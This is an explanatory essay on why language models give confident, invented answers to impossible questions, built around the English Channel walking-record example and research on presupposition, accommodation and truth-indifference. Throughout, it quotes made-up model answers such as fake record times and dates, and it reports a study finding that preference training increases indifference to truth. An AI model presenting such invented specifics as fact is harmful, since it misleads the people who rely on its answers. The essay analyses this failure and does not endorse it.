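# Why language models confidently answer impossible questions

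## The Channel question and the kinds of question that have no answer

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run on these models, and people mostly use them to ask questions. Some questions have no valid answer. A person who hears one will usually object to it or ask what the speaker means, but language models have often answered with a made-up name, figure or date, in the same tone as their correct answers. Journalists and engineers tend to call such output a hallucination. A more exact word is confabulation, which means an invented, specific answer stated as fact.

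Explanations for why language models confidently answer impossible questions differ. The models may not understand the questions, or they may understand them and play along. Their training may have rewarded answering over objecting. A model may also register internally that something is wrong with a question and answer it anyway. A question about the English Channel has become the stock example in this debate.

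### Two answers to one question

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter publicized the question in a June 2022 essay for The Economist. He and a colleague, David Bender, had been inventing questions to trip up GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* includes nine of the exchanges. In the first, he and Bender asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, and GPT-3 answered "18 hours and 33 minutes". Hofstadter concluded that there were no concepts behind the model's fluent prose. He described the nine exchanges as samples, so GPT-3 may have handled other questions better. He did not say which version of GPT-3 they used or whether they gave it any instructions beforehand.

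ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, gave a fuller answer. Satyen K. Bordoloi, a journalist in Mumbai, asked it for the world record for crossing the Channel "entirely on foot". ChatGPT named Christof Wandratsch of Germany as the holder and added that he "completed the crossing in 14 hours and 51 minutes on August 14, 2020". Bordoloi's article is undated, but his later piece, *AI hallucinations are a lie*, puts the exchange in 2023. He says the answer went viral and several papers have quoted it. This single reply shows that ChatGPT could answer in this way, but not how often it did, because chatbots' answers vary from one run to the next.

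### The answer taken apart

Wandratsch is a real Channel swimmer. According to The Independent's *German sets record time for swim across the Channel*, he was 38 when he swam the roughly 21 miles between Dover and Calais in seven hours and three minutes, while officials of the Channel Swimming and Piloting Federation adjudicated from an accompanying boat. He took 14 minutes off a record that had stood since 1994. Osborne and Whitten, who reported from a boat on the day of the swim, 1 August, give the time as 7 hours, 3 minutes and 53 seconds in *Christof Wandratsch Breaks English Channel World Record*. Openwaterpedia's *English Channel*, a reference page for open-water swimmers, lists a time one second faster and gives the year as 2005.

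| Part of the answer | ChatGPT's version | Wandratsch's record crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Entirely on foot | Swimming |
| Holder | Christof Wandratsch | Christof Wandratsch |
| Country | Germany | Germany |
| Time | 14 h 51 min | 7 h 3 min 52 s |
| Date | 14 August 2020 | 1 August 2005 |
| Standing | Current world record | World record until August 2007 |

The name and country match, and both are associated with the words "record" and "English Channel", but the time is more than double the real one and the date is fifteen years too late.

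ChatGPT's invented time of 14 hours 51 minutes would not have been a swimming record in 2020, the year ChatGPT gave for it. Gertrude Ederle swam the Channel twelve minutes faster in August 1926, according to the list of successive records kept by the Daily News of Open Water Swimming. Over 21 miles, ChatGPT's time works out to about 1.4 miles an hour, which is very slow for a walker. Both models' invented times do resemble early swimming records, however. ChatGPT's falls between Enrico Tiraboschi's 16 hours 33 minutes of 1923 and Ederle's 14 hours 39 minutes, and GPT-3's 18 hours 33 minutes falls between Matthew Webb's 21 hours 45 minutes of 1875 and Tiraboschi's time. The month is also plausible, because swimmers have set most of the Channel records in August and early September.

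If ChatGPT had treated "on foot" as a slip and recalled the men's swimming record, it should have given the name and time of Trent Grimsey of Australia, who held the record in early 2023 with a 2012 crossing of 6 hours 55 minutes. Instead it gave a swimmer with strong links to the topic, a time roughly right for a slow swim, and a date in the right season. This pattern suggests the model filled each place in the sentence with something typical of Channel crossings. That is an inference from the output alone, because OpenAI has not released the model behind that reply and outsiders cannot trace how it produced the name.

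ChatGPT's answer follows the form people use when they write about records. Guinness World Records' *Fastest crossing of the English Channel swimming (male)* describes the swim that beat Grimsey's under the headings who, what, where and when. ChatGPT supplied a who, a what and a when, and the question had already supplied the where. It answered sensible record questions the same way. In *ChatGPT is terrible at records*, a post on a personal blog, mxeddie (2023) asked for the most "keepy uppies" anyone had done, meaning consecutive touches that keep a football off the ground. ChatGPT replied that the record "is held by" Dan Magness and added a time of 26 hours 30 minutes, a date in March 2010 and a place, London. mxeddie found this believable until a rephrased question exposed the problem: the reply gave a number of hours when the original question had asked for a number of touches. ChatGPT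 had kept to the usual form of a record even where it did not fit the question.

### One token at a time

Some of this follows from the way a language model generates text. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model takes all the text so far, including the user's question, and calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one, usually by a weighted draw that favours the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the slightly longer text. If q stands for the question and x₁, x₂, x₃ for the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

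P(reply | q) = P(x₁ | q) × P(x₂ | q, x₁) × P(x₃ | q, x₁, x₂) × …

Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's Bing when it gained a chatbot, said that Bing tries to produce "the highest probability continuation of the string" (quoted in Willison, 2023). He added that this continuation is very often correct.

Because each token depends on those before it, the first few words of a reply strongly affect the rest. A reply that opens with "There is no" will probably go on to correct the asker. ChatGPT instead began by repeating the question's phrase "the world record for crossing the English Channel entirely on foot", and with it the assumption that such a record exists. The sentence could still have continued "is not something anyone could hold", but people rarely write sentences like that, so a model trained on what people write gives that continuation little probability. After "is held by", the next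 words will almost always be a name. A time and a date follow, because sentences about records usually include them.

Suppose that after "is held by" the model spreads its probability over dozens of names, and the name it draws had a 5 per cent chance, the time 2 per cent and the date 1 per cent. The chance of that exact combination is 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.01, or one in a hundred thousand, so the model would almost certainly give different details if run again. The answer still sounds sure because the reader can't see these probabilities, and the sentence has the same grammar and tone as one in which every token had a probability close to 1, such as a statement that Paris is the capital of France.

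Still, generating text token by token does not force a model to make an error. A model can open with an objection, or retract a false sentence after writing it. Token-by-token generation explains the detail that comes after the opening, but not why the model opens as it does, and the rival explanations differ on that point.

The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, developers have the model predict each next token in a vast body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. "They're really just sort of designed to predict the next word," Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in a 2023 interview with O'Brien in *Chatbots in trouble*, and he expected some of those predictions to be inaccurate. Developers do not label sentences as true or false in pretraining, so the model learns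 to predict the text of a novel in the same way as the text of an almanac.

Post-training, the later stages of training, turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers give the model examples of good replies, collect ratings of the replies it produces, and adjust it towards those that earn high ratings or other rewards. ChatGPT had been through post-training before Bordoloi put his question to it. It is unclear whether the version of GPT-3 that Hofstadter and Bender questioned had, because in 2022 OpenAI offered some versions with some post-training and others with none, and Hofstadter's essay does not settle which one they used. ChatGPT's reply is enough to show that the fault is not limited to text predictors without post-training.

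### Whether anyone has crossed the Channel on foot

The Channel question is also less absurd than Hofstadter meant it to be. A railway tunnel has run under the Channel since 1994, and in 2015 Abdel Rahman Haroun, a Sudanese asylum seeker, walked nearly its whole length in about 11 hours. The British authorities prosecuted him but also granted him asylum. Essays on GPT-3 by the writer Gwern cite a news report of the asylum decision and another about the racing cyclist Chris Froome, who rode through the tunnel with permission.

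There is also a story that someone crossed the Channel on the surface in 1978, wearing floating shoes. It probably comes from a page of The Vidette of 29 August 1978, which Gwern's references list directly before an item on "walking on water" in the Panama Canal. The listing alone is weak evidence, and without a name, a time or a witness, the crossing should count as unconfirmed.

Whether Haroun's walk makes the question answerable depends on the wording. Hofstadter and Bender asked about walking "across" the Channel, and a walk under the seabed arguably counts, since a train passenger is also said to cross the Channel. Bordoloi's "entirely on foot" is stricter, and Haroun, who walked nearly all of the tunnel, falls just short of it. Both versions also concern a world record, which requires more than a crossing. The Channel Swimming and Piloting Federation ratifies record swims, but nobody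 ratifies unauthorized walks through the railway tunnel.

A phrase like "the world record for walking across the Channel" therefore carries several presuppositions, or unstated assumptions: that people can walk across, that somebody has, and that somebody keeps official times. If the tunnel counts, the first is true and the second very nearly is, but the third is still false. The models' answers would also still be wrong, because neither GPT-3's 18 hours 33 minutes nor ChatGPT's 14 hours 51 minutes is close to 11 hours, and Wandratsch had nothing to do with the tunnel.

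### What a good reply would contain

A good reply would need only three or four sentences to explain that no such record exists, because nobody can walk on open sea, and to offer the most closely related facts. If the asker had swimming in mind, the useful fact would be that Andreas Waschburger of Germany swam from Kent to Cap Gris-Nez in 6 hours 45 minutes 25 seconds on 8 September 2023, the time in the Guinness entry. If the asker had half-remembered a news story, the reply would include Haroun.

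A model rejects the premise when it tells the asker what is wrong with the question, and abstains when it declines to answer, for instance by replying "I don't know". Abstaining on the Channel question would be harmless but poor, because "I don't know the record" still implies that a record exists. Developers also have reasons to limit abstention. Parakhin complained that clamping down on Bing's made-up answers makes it say "I don't know" all the time, which he called "super-boring". He would have preferred a less confident tone.

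A model can reject a false premise and still accept part of it. Under Bordoloi's first article, a reader posted two later replies, apparently from ChatGPT, and remarked that it seemed to be learning. The reply about the Channel correctly denies that any recognised record exists and calls the feat "technically impossible". It then warns that currents, tides and high waves make crossing on foot unsafe "even for experienced swimmers" and recommends against trying, as if the walk were possible but dangerous. The other reply answers a question from Hofstadter's essay about the second time the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt. It correctly states that the bridge has never left San Francisco, but then suggests that the asker may be confusing it with another bridge that did travel across Egypt. The comment is undated and does not identify the version of the model, so it does not establish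 when the behaviour changed. Newer models reject the best-known examples far more reliably, though they still answer others.

### Kinds of question without an answer

The nine questions Hofstadter presented as a single batch of nonsense are flawed in different ways, so a model needs different abilities to catch them.

The Golden Gate Bridge question rests on the false premise that the bridge has been moved. Its concepts are compatible, since bridges are sometimes moved. In the late 1960s, for example, engineers dismantled London Bridge and shipped it to Arizona. Recognizing the false premise therefore requires knowledge of the Golden Gate Bridge itself. The phrase "for the second time" also presupposes an earlier move. GPT-3 gave the date as October 2016 without disputing either premise. The Channel question, on its ordinary reading, also rests on a false premise.

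Other questions combine concepts that do not fit together. Hofstadter and Bender asked how many pieces of sound there are in a typical cumulonimbus cloud, and GPT-3 estimated around 1,000. Sound does not come in countable pieces, so no survey of clouds could confirm or correct that number. They also asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, and GPT-3 answered toast and fruit. Objecting to these questions requires only a basic understanding of what sound is and what kinds of things eat, not special facts about clouds or eggs.

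It is not always obvious which kind a question is. For example, they asked why President Obama does not have a prime number of friends. The question presupposes that the number is not prime, which nobody has established, and asks for a reason where there would be none beyond the count itself. It is not quite a clash of concepts, because friends can be counted and the count can be prime. GPT-3 introduced a clash when it replied that Obama does not have a prime number of friends "because he is not a prime ...".

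Formal impossibility is stricter, because mathematics or logic rules out any answer. A standard example is "What is the largest prime number?" If you multiply all the primes on any finite list and add 1, the result leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by each of them, so it must have a prime factor that isn't on the list. No finite list can therefore contain every prime, which means there is no largest one. A model can in principle prove that this question has no answer, which it cannot do for the bridge question. A good reply would again point to a related question that does have an answer, such as "What is the largest *known* prime?"

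Questions about an invented entity presuppose the existence of a person, book or place that the asker made up. Bordoloi's later article describes how Anthropic researchers asked a Claude model about "Michael Batkin", a name they had invented. The model replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name. Strictly, this is another false premise, but it deserves a separate heading because it is hard to be sure the premise is false. Nothing about the name is absurd, and an obscure Michael Batkin may well exist. The model can reject outright the premise that eggs eat breakfast, but it can honestly report only that it has no record of Batkin.

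These are all impossible questions, meaning that they have no valid answer, whether because a premise is false, the concepts do not fit together or a formal rule rules one out. Unanswerable questions are a wider class that also includes sound questions whose answer exists but cannot be known from the available evidence. The current record for swimming the Channel is an example. The ChatGPT that mxeddie questioned in November 2023 gave January 2022 as the date of its last knowledge update, and Waschburger had set his record two months before mxeddie's post. Asking that model for the current record would have been reasonable, but its training text could not have contained the answer. The right reply would have been to give Grimsey's time with a warning about the date, or to abstain. Rejecting the premise would have been a mistake, because nothing was wrong with the question.

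Some of Hofstadter's questions look impossible but have answers. He and Bender asked GPT-3 how many parts a violin will break into if somebody drops a jelly bean on it. The wording presupposes that the violin will break, but it will stay in one piece. GPT-3 answered four. When they asked the same about dropping a grain of salt on the Andromeda galaxy, GPT-3 predicted an infinite number of parts. "I don't know" would be nearly as bad an answer to the violin question as "four", since anyone who knows what a jelly bean is can tell that the violin won't break.

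## The view that models do not understand what they are asked

### Cluelessly clueless

The simplest explanation for a silly answer is that the model did not understand the question. Hofstadter drew this conclusion from his nine exchanges with GPT-3, whose answers he called "cluelessly clueless". He meant that GPT-3 has absorbed a huge amount of text but has no concepts, so nothing in it corresponds to knowing what a bridge or a country is. He also meant that it has no sense of its own ignorance, so it cannot tell when it has gone beyond what that text supports and started producing nonsense.

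One pair of questions supports his case especially well. He and Bender asked GPT-3 when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported for the second time across Egypt, then swapped the nouns: "When was Egypt transported for the second time across the Golden Gate Bridge?" GPT-3 gave a date for both, answering the second with 13 October 2017. Engineers have moved bridges, but nobody can carry a country over one. Anyone who knows what the two names refer to will see this difference, but GPT-3's answers show no sign of it.

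Hofstadter's account of how such answers arise is less convincing. He reasoned that GPT-3 had presumably read nothing about dropping a grain of salt on the Andromeda galaxy, so it "just starts babbling randomly". But the answers aren't random, since GPT-3 gave dates when he asked "when" and quantities when he asked "how many", always in good grammar. It handled the form of each question correctly but failed to object that the event could not happen.

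He also explained why GPT-3 had impressed many people. They asked it easy questions, whose answers are already in publicly available text, and took its replies as signs of thinking. On this account, a correct answer to an ordinary question is weak evidence of understanding, and questions nobody has written about are a better test.

He allowed that networks combining language with sight, hearing and physical action might eventually form flexible concepts and recognise absurd questions as absurd. Consciousness, the main subject of his essay, would also require the system to know itself as well as people know themselves. So by his account, a model could learn to reject the Egypt question without being conscious.

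The main reply to Hofstadter is that GPT-3's failure to object to nonsense questions does not show that it could not tell sense from nonsense. A student may make up an answer to a meaningless exam question because they assume the teacher wants one. GPT-3 did reject nonsense questions when its instructions allowed for them. Hofstadter's nine exchanges did not test it with such instructions, so they cannot show whether it failed to recognize the nonsense or recognized it and made up answers anyway.

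### The grape juice test

Gary Marcus, an entrepreneur and emeritus professor at New York University, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist there, had made a similar case two years earlier. Most of their prompts were openings of short stories for GPT-3 to continue, and they judged whether the continuations made sense. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the 157 tests in August 2020. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* reports 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and calls these numbers "essentially meaningless". Marcus and Davis had written the prompts to be hard. They had tried them out on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it handled well without recording them. The 45 per cent success rate therefore does not show how often GPT-3 failed in ordinary use, though the individual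 failures still need explaining.

In the best-known example, somebody with a bad cold absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis argue in *GPT-3, Bloviator* that it wrote this because similar phrases often follow phrases like "you can't smell anything" and "so you drink it". In their view, GPT-3 learns which words go together but never infers that grape juice is a drink.

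Marcus and Davis's full list of results strengthens this explanation. They ran the same story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant in place of the grape juice. With GPT-3 set to always pick the likeliest continuation, the drinker ended up in hospital in all three versions. They scored these as successes, but the results look less impressive because the drinker fared even worse with grape juice, the only harmless ingredient. This suggests that the wording of the story affected GPT-3's answers more than the liquid did.

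Still, these prompts are stories, not impossible questions. A writer who mentions a blocked nose and a suspect drink is usually preparing the reader for a poisoning, so GPT-3 may have been following the conventions of fiction. The tests are evidence about whether GPT-3 understood everyday situations, but only indirect evidence about why it failed to reject a false premise.

Marcus and Davis expected defenders of GPT-3 to say that a different wording would get the right answer, so they supplied one. Their longer prompt explains that some mixtures are dangerous and others fine, tells the same story, and offers two options. GPT-3 correctly chose "This is a safe mixture." An optimist would conclude that GPT-3 had the knowledge and the first wording failed to draw it out. Marcus and Davis answer that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. That is a good reason not to rely on GPT-3,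 but a weaker reason to think it lacked the knowledge. One correct choice between two options is weak evidence either way, because guessing would be right half the time. A fair test would ask the model about many safe and dangerous mixtures in the same format.

### Speech without regard for truth

Marcus and Davis end their essay by calling GPT-3 "a fluent spouter of bullshit". In 2024 three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, argued that the word applies to ChatGPT. They use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition, which Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes alongside their paper. In Frankfurt's account, a bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true, whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth to misrepresent the facts or his beliefs about them. The bullshitter hides "his enterprise", or what he is up to.

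Hicks, Humphries and Slater call speech "soft" bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to its truth, and "hard" bullshit if the speaker also means to mislead the audience about his aims. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, whether or not it has intentions. Without intentions it can't intend to convey truths, and any intentions it does have come from its design, which is to produce a likely continuation of the text rather than an accurate one. They admit that a rock doesn't care about truth either, but it doesn't produce sentences that look like assertions. They are more tentative about hard bullshit, because that would require ChatGPT to have something like an intention to pass for an ordinary conversation partner.

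The thesis of Hicks and his colleagues differs from Hofstadter's, because a politician who bluffs may understand the question. Indifference to truth could therefore explain the Channel answer even if ChatGPT had every concept it needed. But the thesis explains little about impossible questions in particular, because it gives no reason to expect an invented record rather than an objection. If ChatGPT had replied that nobody can walk on the sea, Hicks and his colleagues would have to call that bullshit too, since the same process would have produced it.

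Andrew Routledge, a political theorist at the University of Liverpool, rejects the label "bullshit" in *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025). He argues that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive and that the concept loses its point without one. An actor rehearsing a play doesn't care whether his lines are true, but he isn't bullshitting. Routledge also denies that models are indifferent to truth in practice. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, yet it helps people find north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. He adds that how well this works depends on the training data and later fine-tuning. Routledge reviews three earlier replies to the Glasgow philosophers in the journal article behind the piece, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), and finds that none fully meets their argument on its own terms.

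His compass also helps explain why impossible questions cause trouble. People have written "Romeo and Juliet" so often that the likely word is also the true one. But Egypt never crossed the Golden Gate Bridge, so no date for the crossing can be correct, however likely it looks. The correct reply would be to object to the question, and a model does that only if an objection is also the likely reply. Routledge accepts that these systems lack understanding, so his argument does not refute Hofstadter's view.

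If language models' indifference to truth came simply from predicting the next token, post-training should not affect it much. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured this indifference in two of Meta's small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards the replies people prefer. The paper concludes that this training systematically produces bullshit. If so, indifference to truth comes in degrees and depends partly on what developers reward.

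### The argument from low priors

A commenter on the online forum LessWrong made Hofstadter's argument more precise. People rarely ask nonsense questions, so a model that has learned from their text should have a low prior (the probability assigned before looking at the question) that any given question is nonsense. Only strong evidence can overturn that prior, and finding it requires understanding the subject. Someone who knows how wide bridges are and how large countries are will see at once that the Egypt question is nonsense, but a student in a hard exam on an unfamiliar topic may never put the chance of a trick question above 5 per cent.

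Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how much evidence this takes:

odds after reading the question = odds before × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is how many times more often the question's features appear in nonsense questions than in sensible ones. Suppose a model should object once it is 80 per cent confident that a question is nonsense (odds of 4 to 1). The commenter guesses that the prior probability of a nonsense question is about 1 in 10,000 normally, and about 1 in 3 if somebody has announced that some questions will be nonsense. Both figures are guesses, so the table adds a value between them.

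| Prior that the question is nonsense | Prior odds | Evidence needed to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 1 to 2 | 8 to 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | 396 to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 9,999 | 39,996 to 1, or about 40,000 to 1 |

GPT-3 could reject nonsense when told to expect it, but Hofstadter's side can reply that this didn't require understanding. After such a warning, a model can rely on simple cues, such as that "Obama" and "prime number" come from unrelated subjects, or that people hardly ever write about transporting Egypt. Suppose such a cue is eight times as common in nonsense questions as in sensible ones. If one question in three is nonsense, the cue raises the probability that a question is nonsense to 80 per cent, but if only one in 10,000 is, the cue raises it to less than 0.1 per cent. In the second case, a program that called every question sensible would be wrong only once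 in 10,000 questions, and a program that relied on simple cues would struggle to do better.

The weak point is the claim that *only* understanding can supply evidence of 40,000 to 1. Superficial cues can provide nearly as much if they are independent, because their odds multiply. Five cues of 8 to 1 make 32,768 to 1, which raises the prior of 1 in 10,000 to about 77 per cent. Cues in real questions overlap, so their combined evidence would be weaker, but a large model can pick up a great many of them. Rejecting nonsense without being warned to expect it is therefore good evidence that a model understands, but not proof.

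A model may answer a question without objecting even if it estimates that the question is probably nonsense. The commenter points out that a model predicting human text has to predict, among other things, whether a person would call the question nonsense. But people who recognise a silly question often give a silly answer, and a model that has learned from them may do the same.

### What would count against the view

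If models respond to wording rather than meaning, they should answer impossible questions that sound ordinary and also object to valid questions that sound odd. For example, London Bridge was moved to Arizona, though this sounds about as unlikely as the Golden Gate Bridge being moved across Egypt, which never happened. Testing this would require new questions, because Hofstadter's have been in print since 2022 and later models may have learned the right replies to them.

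A more direct test would be to check the model's knowledge separately by asking, in many different wordings, whether anyone can carry a country over a bridge. If the model reliably answered no but still gave a date for Egypt's crossing, it would have the relevant knowledge, and the date would need another explanation. A signal inside the model that separated impossible questions from sound ones would count against the claim that it cannot tell when it is babbling, provided the signal did not merely reflect odd wording. If a model trained only on text reliably rejected new absurd questions, that would refute Hofstadter's suggestion that doing so might require sight, hearing and physical action.

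### Hofstadter's change of mind

About a year after his essay, Hofstadter no longer held the view in this form. In *Doug Hofstadter*, an episode of Amy Jo Kim's podcast posted in June 2023, he said that some people regard everything ChatGPT produces as meaningless symbols from a system with no understanding. He called this "a misleading and misled opinion".

His reason goes back to a program he wrote in the 1960s that strung together random sentences. He said its words had no meaning because they did not track anything in the world. In his view, words acquire meaning when they correspond to real things consistently and over a long time, and he thought the words of today's systems do this "a great deal". The systems still produced nonsense, and he had recently seen ChatGPT offer a proof that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, although n = 1 gives 4. But such lapses were becoming rarer,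 and he felt he had to start attributing meaning to the systems, along with ideas, thinking and some degree of consciousness. In 2022 he had said machine consciousness was at least decades away, but had asked readers not to hold him to it.

Changing his mind didn't make Hofstadter like the systems any better. In an essay for The Atlantic that summer, quoted in *Hofstadter on LLMs* (2023), he called them "repellent and threatening to humanity", partly because they flood the world with fakery. He told Kim that their progress terrified him. According to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he had been voicing such worries in private since at least 2014, so the change in his public statements may look more sudden than it was.

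Hofstadter reported no new experiments in the interview, and he was talking about newer systems, so he may still have been right about GPT-3. But his standard had changed. In 2022 he took nine absurd answers as proof that there were no concepts behind the words. In 2023 he judged systems by how well their words track the world overall, and by that standard a few absurd answers are not enough to show that a system lacks concepts.

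## The view that models play along with the question

### Permission to object

In June 2022, soon after Hofstadter's essay came out, a reader responded with an experiment. The reader's prompt warned that some questions might be nonsense and instructed GPT-3 to answer those with "yo be real" and to answer questions about real events normally. GPT-3 then answered the essay's nonsense questions with "yo be real" and the ordinary questions normally. The reader concluded that GPT-3 could distinguish sense from nonsense, and that Hofstadter had never prompted it to do so.

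On this view, models give absurd answers because those answers fit the conversation. Somebody who asks for a world record normally expects a name and a time, so the model supplies them. "Playing along" means that the model has information that would support an objection but produces the kind of reply that would follow if the question were sound. The phrase does not imply that the model is humouring anybody.

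The design had strengths. The reader flipped a coin before each question to decide whether it would be nonsense, so GPT-3 could not do well by alternating its answers. The reader also left every setting at its default and published the first and only run. But a single short run is weak evidence of reliability, and the version of GPT-3 may not have been the one Hofstadter used. The argument from low priors also applies, because GPT-3 was told in advance to expect nonsense.

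The reader had also left out the Channel question, the best known of the set. When a commenter added it to the transcript, GPT-3 invented an answer even though the instruction still allowed it to object. It replied that the record was 14 hours 45 minutes, "set by Polly Glynn in 1994". Glynn is a British lawyer known for representing asylum seekers and migrants. The commenter wondered whether GPT-3 had picked up a faint link between walking the Channel and asylum cases, but nobody can check that from the reply.

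### What else GPT-3 dismissed

Other commenters kept the instruction and changed the questions. One asked when the first undersea tunnel from Madagascar to Africa was built, and GPT-3 correctly answered "yo be real". But it gave the same answer when asked who President Warren Harding's great-grandparents were, and how large a house the American writer Lysander Spooner grew up in. Both questions make sense, though few people could answer them. It also rejected another commenter's multiplication problem, which contained a long decimal.

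The replies also depended on how the software sampled them. On a rerun, GPT-3 named Harding's great-grandparents as "Amos and Abigail Harding", which seems to be wrong, and further samples produced other names. The commenter then had the software generate twenty replies to each question and keep the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. With this method, GPT-3 answered that there was no record of a Madagascar tunnel, or of the size of Spooner's house. These answers, from the same model, are better than either "yo be real" or an invented figure. A single answer from GPT-3, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence of what it could do.

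Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, rather than sensible questions from nonsensical ones. He also saw a flaw in the instruction, since people say things like "yo be real" to sensible questions too, if they couldn't be expected to know the answer. He therefore offered GPT-3 a third option, "I don't know", and gave it an example of each kind of reply.

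GPT-3 still responded "yo be real" when Davis asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, a sensible question whose answer is no. It also dismissed a question about whether any Dutch landscape paintings are within a mile of a hot dog stand. It responded "I don't know" when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the Iliad. It answered seven questions, five of them correctly. Davis judged that it sorted the questions better than chance but "certainly not" reliably, and noted that his sample of about 25 was very small.

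His results do not fully fit his own suspicion either. GPT-3 said "I don't know" when asked for the name of the prophet Amos's mother, but "yo be real" when asked for the name of Amos's pet lobster. Both questions are unusual, but GPT-3 dismissed only the absurd one. Together, the experiments suggest that it had some ability to recognise nonsense but also tended to dismiss whatever was unfamiliar.

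### How one invented answer leads to the next

Commenters on the 2022 experiment also pointed out that earlier answers in a transcript affect later ones, just as the first words of a reply affect the rest. If the first answer is an invented date, the transcript looks like a text in which absurd questions get absurd answers, so the most likely continuation is another absurd answer.

A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose half of all such transcripts are spoofs, in which the answerer makes something up 90 per cent of the time, and half are serious, in which that happens only 10 per cent of the time. Before any answer, the chance of an invented one is

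0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

An invented first answer raises the probability that the transcript is a spoof from 50 to 90 per cent. The chance that the next answer will also be invented is then

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

After a second invented answer, the chance that the next one is also invented rises to 89 per cent. If the first answer is an objection instead, the chance that the second is invented falls to 18 per cent. These proportions are made up, and GPT-3 does not literally sort transcripts into two piles, but any system that predicts text from earlier text will show some effect like this.

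Hofstadter's nine answers may therefore not be nine separate pieces of evidence. If he and Bender asked their questions in one session, as some commenters took the essay to imply, the early answers could have shaped the later ones. The "yo be real" transcript has the same problem in reverse, since every early "yo be real" made later ones more likely. But the first answer in a transcript has no earlier answers to shape it. To explain that answer, supporters of this view can turn to the way people talk to each other.

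### Accommodation

People take a great deal for granted when they speak, and listeners usually let them. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis compared a conversation to a baseball game, in which a score records how things stand. The score of a conversation includes what the speakers are taking for granted at that moment. Unlike baseball players, speakers can often change the score by acting as if it were different. If somebody says something that makes sense only given a certain presupposition, and nobody objects, then within limits that presupposition becomes part of the score. Lewis called this accommodation.

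Suppose a colleague says she has to leave early to pick up her sister. You may not have known she had a sister, but you don't stop her to check. You add it to what you know and ask when she'll be back. Conversation would be tedious if people challenged every assumption like this.

The same habit leaves false beliefs uncorrected. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß imagine that Peter asks Mary how old the king of France is. Mary knows that France has no king. If she says "65", Peter will conclude that she believes in the king too. She ought to say something like "wait a minute", but that would tell Peter he is wrong, which people avoid doing to each other. Linguists call this a threat to face, the self-image people try to keep up in company. The paper cites research showing that people use face-saving phrases even with robots, which have no self-image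 to protect.

A model trained on human text has learned from people who behave this way, and accommodating is usually the right policy. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, classified 100 real questions that people had put to chatbots and found a false presupposition in about 13 of them. A model that accepted every premise would be right about the premise roughly 87 per cent of the time. But 13 per cent is far more than the one question in 10,000 assumed to be outright nonsense in the argument from low priors. Most false premises are ordinary mistakes, and they are common enough that ignoring them does harm.

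### Knowing a fact and defending it

If models accommodate, they should answer correctly when asked about a fact directly, but not correct a question that assumes the opposite. Lachenmaier and her colleagues tested this using the positions of four German parties from the Wahl-O-Mat, an official tool that helps voters compare parties. They asked about each position in both ways. For example, a direct question asked whether the AfD, a far-right party, favours permanent border controls between EU countries, which it does. A loaded question asked whether voters resented the fact that the AfD does not favour them.

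When asked the loaded question, Meta's Llama-3-8B said there were signs that many voters were angry about the party's opposition to border controls. The study also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and a small model from the French company Mistral. Each of the three models answered 882 loaded questions three times, and human raters judged the answers. Lachenmaier and her colleagues conclude that the models had significant difficulty rejecting false beliefs. The test was lenient, because it counted an admission of ignorance as a rejection.

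Wording also affects how readily models go along with a question. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites a 2024 study that varied how strongly health questions presupposed a claim. Models agreed with the claim more often when the question presupposed it more strongly, even when the claim was false. The medical facts don't change with the wording, so at least part of the error must come from how models respond to the asker.

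### Vigilance

People accommodate only some assumptions. A listener will accept that a speaker has a sister they hadn't heard of, but not that Egypt crossed the Golden Gate Bridge a second time. The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and his colleagues use the term epistemic vigilance for what keeps people from believing everything they hear. It covers judging whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether the message fits what the listener already knows. *Accommodation and epistemic vigilance* (2026), by Myra Cheng, Robert Hawkins and Dan Jurafsky, combines the two ideas in a pragmatic account of why language models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. Pragmatics is the study of how context and speakers' aims shape what people mean and how they respond.

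The combination explains more than accommodation alone: both why a listener lets premises pass and why a human listener sometimes doesn't. It also raises a difficulty for the view that models play along. A model that accepts Egypt's journey because it never compares the premise with its information about countries has failed to detect the false premise, rather than played along in any strong sense. Hofstadter could agree with that description. The view differs from his only if the model has the relevant information and could use it.

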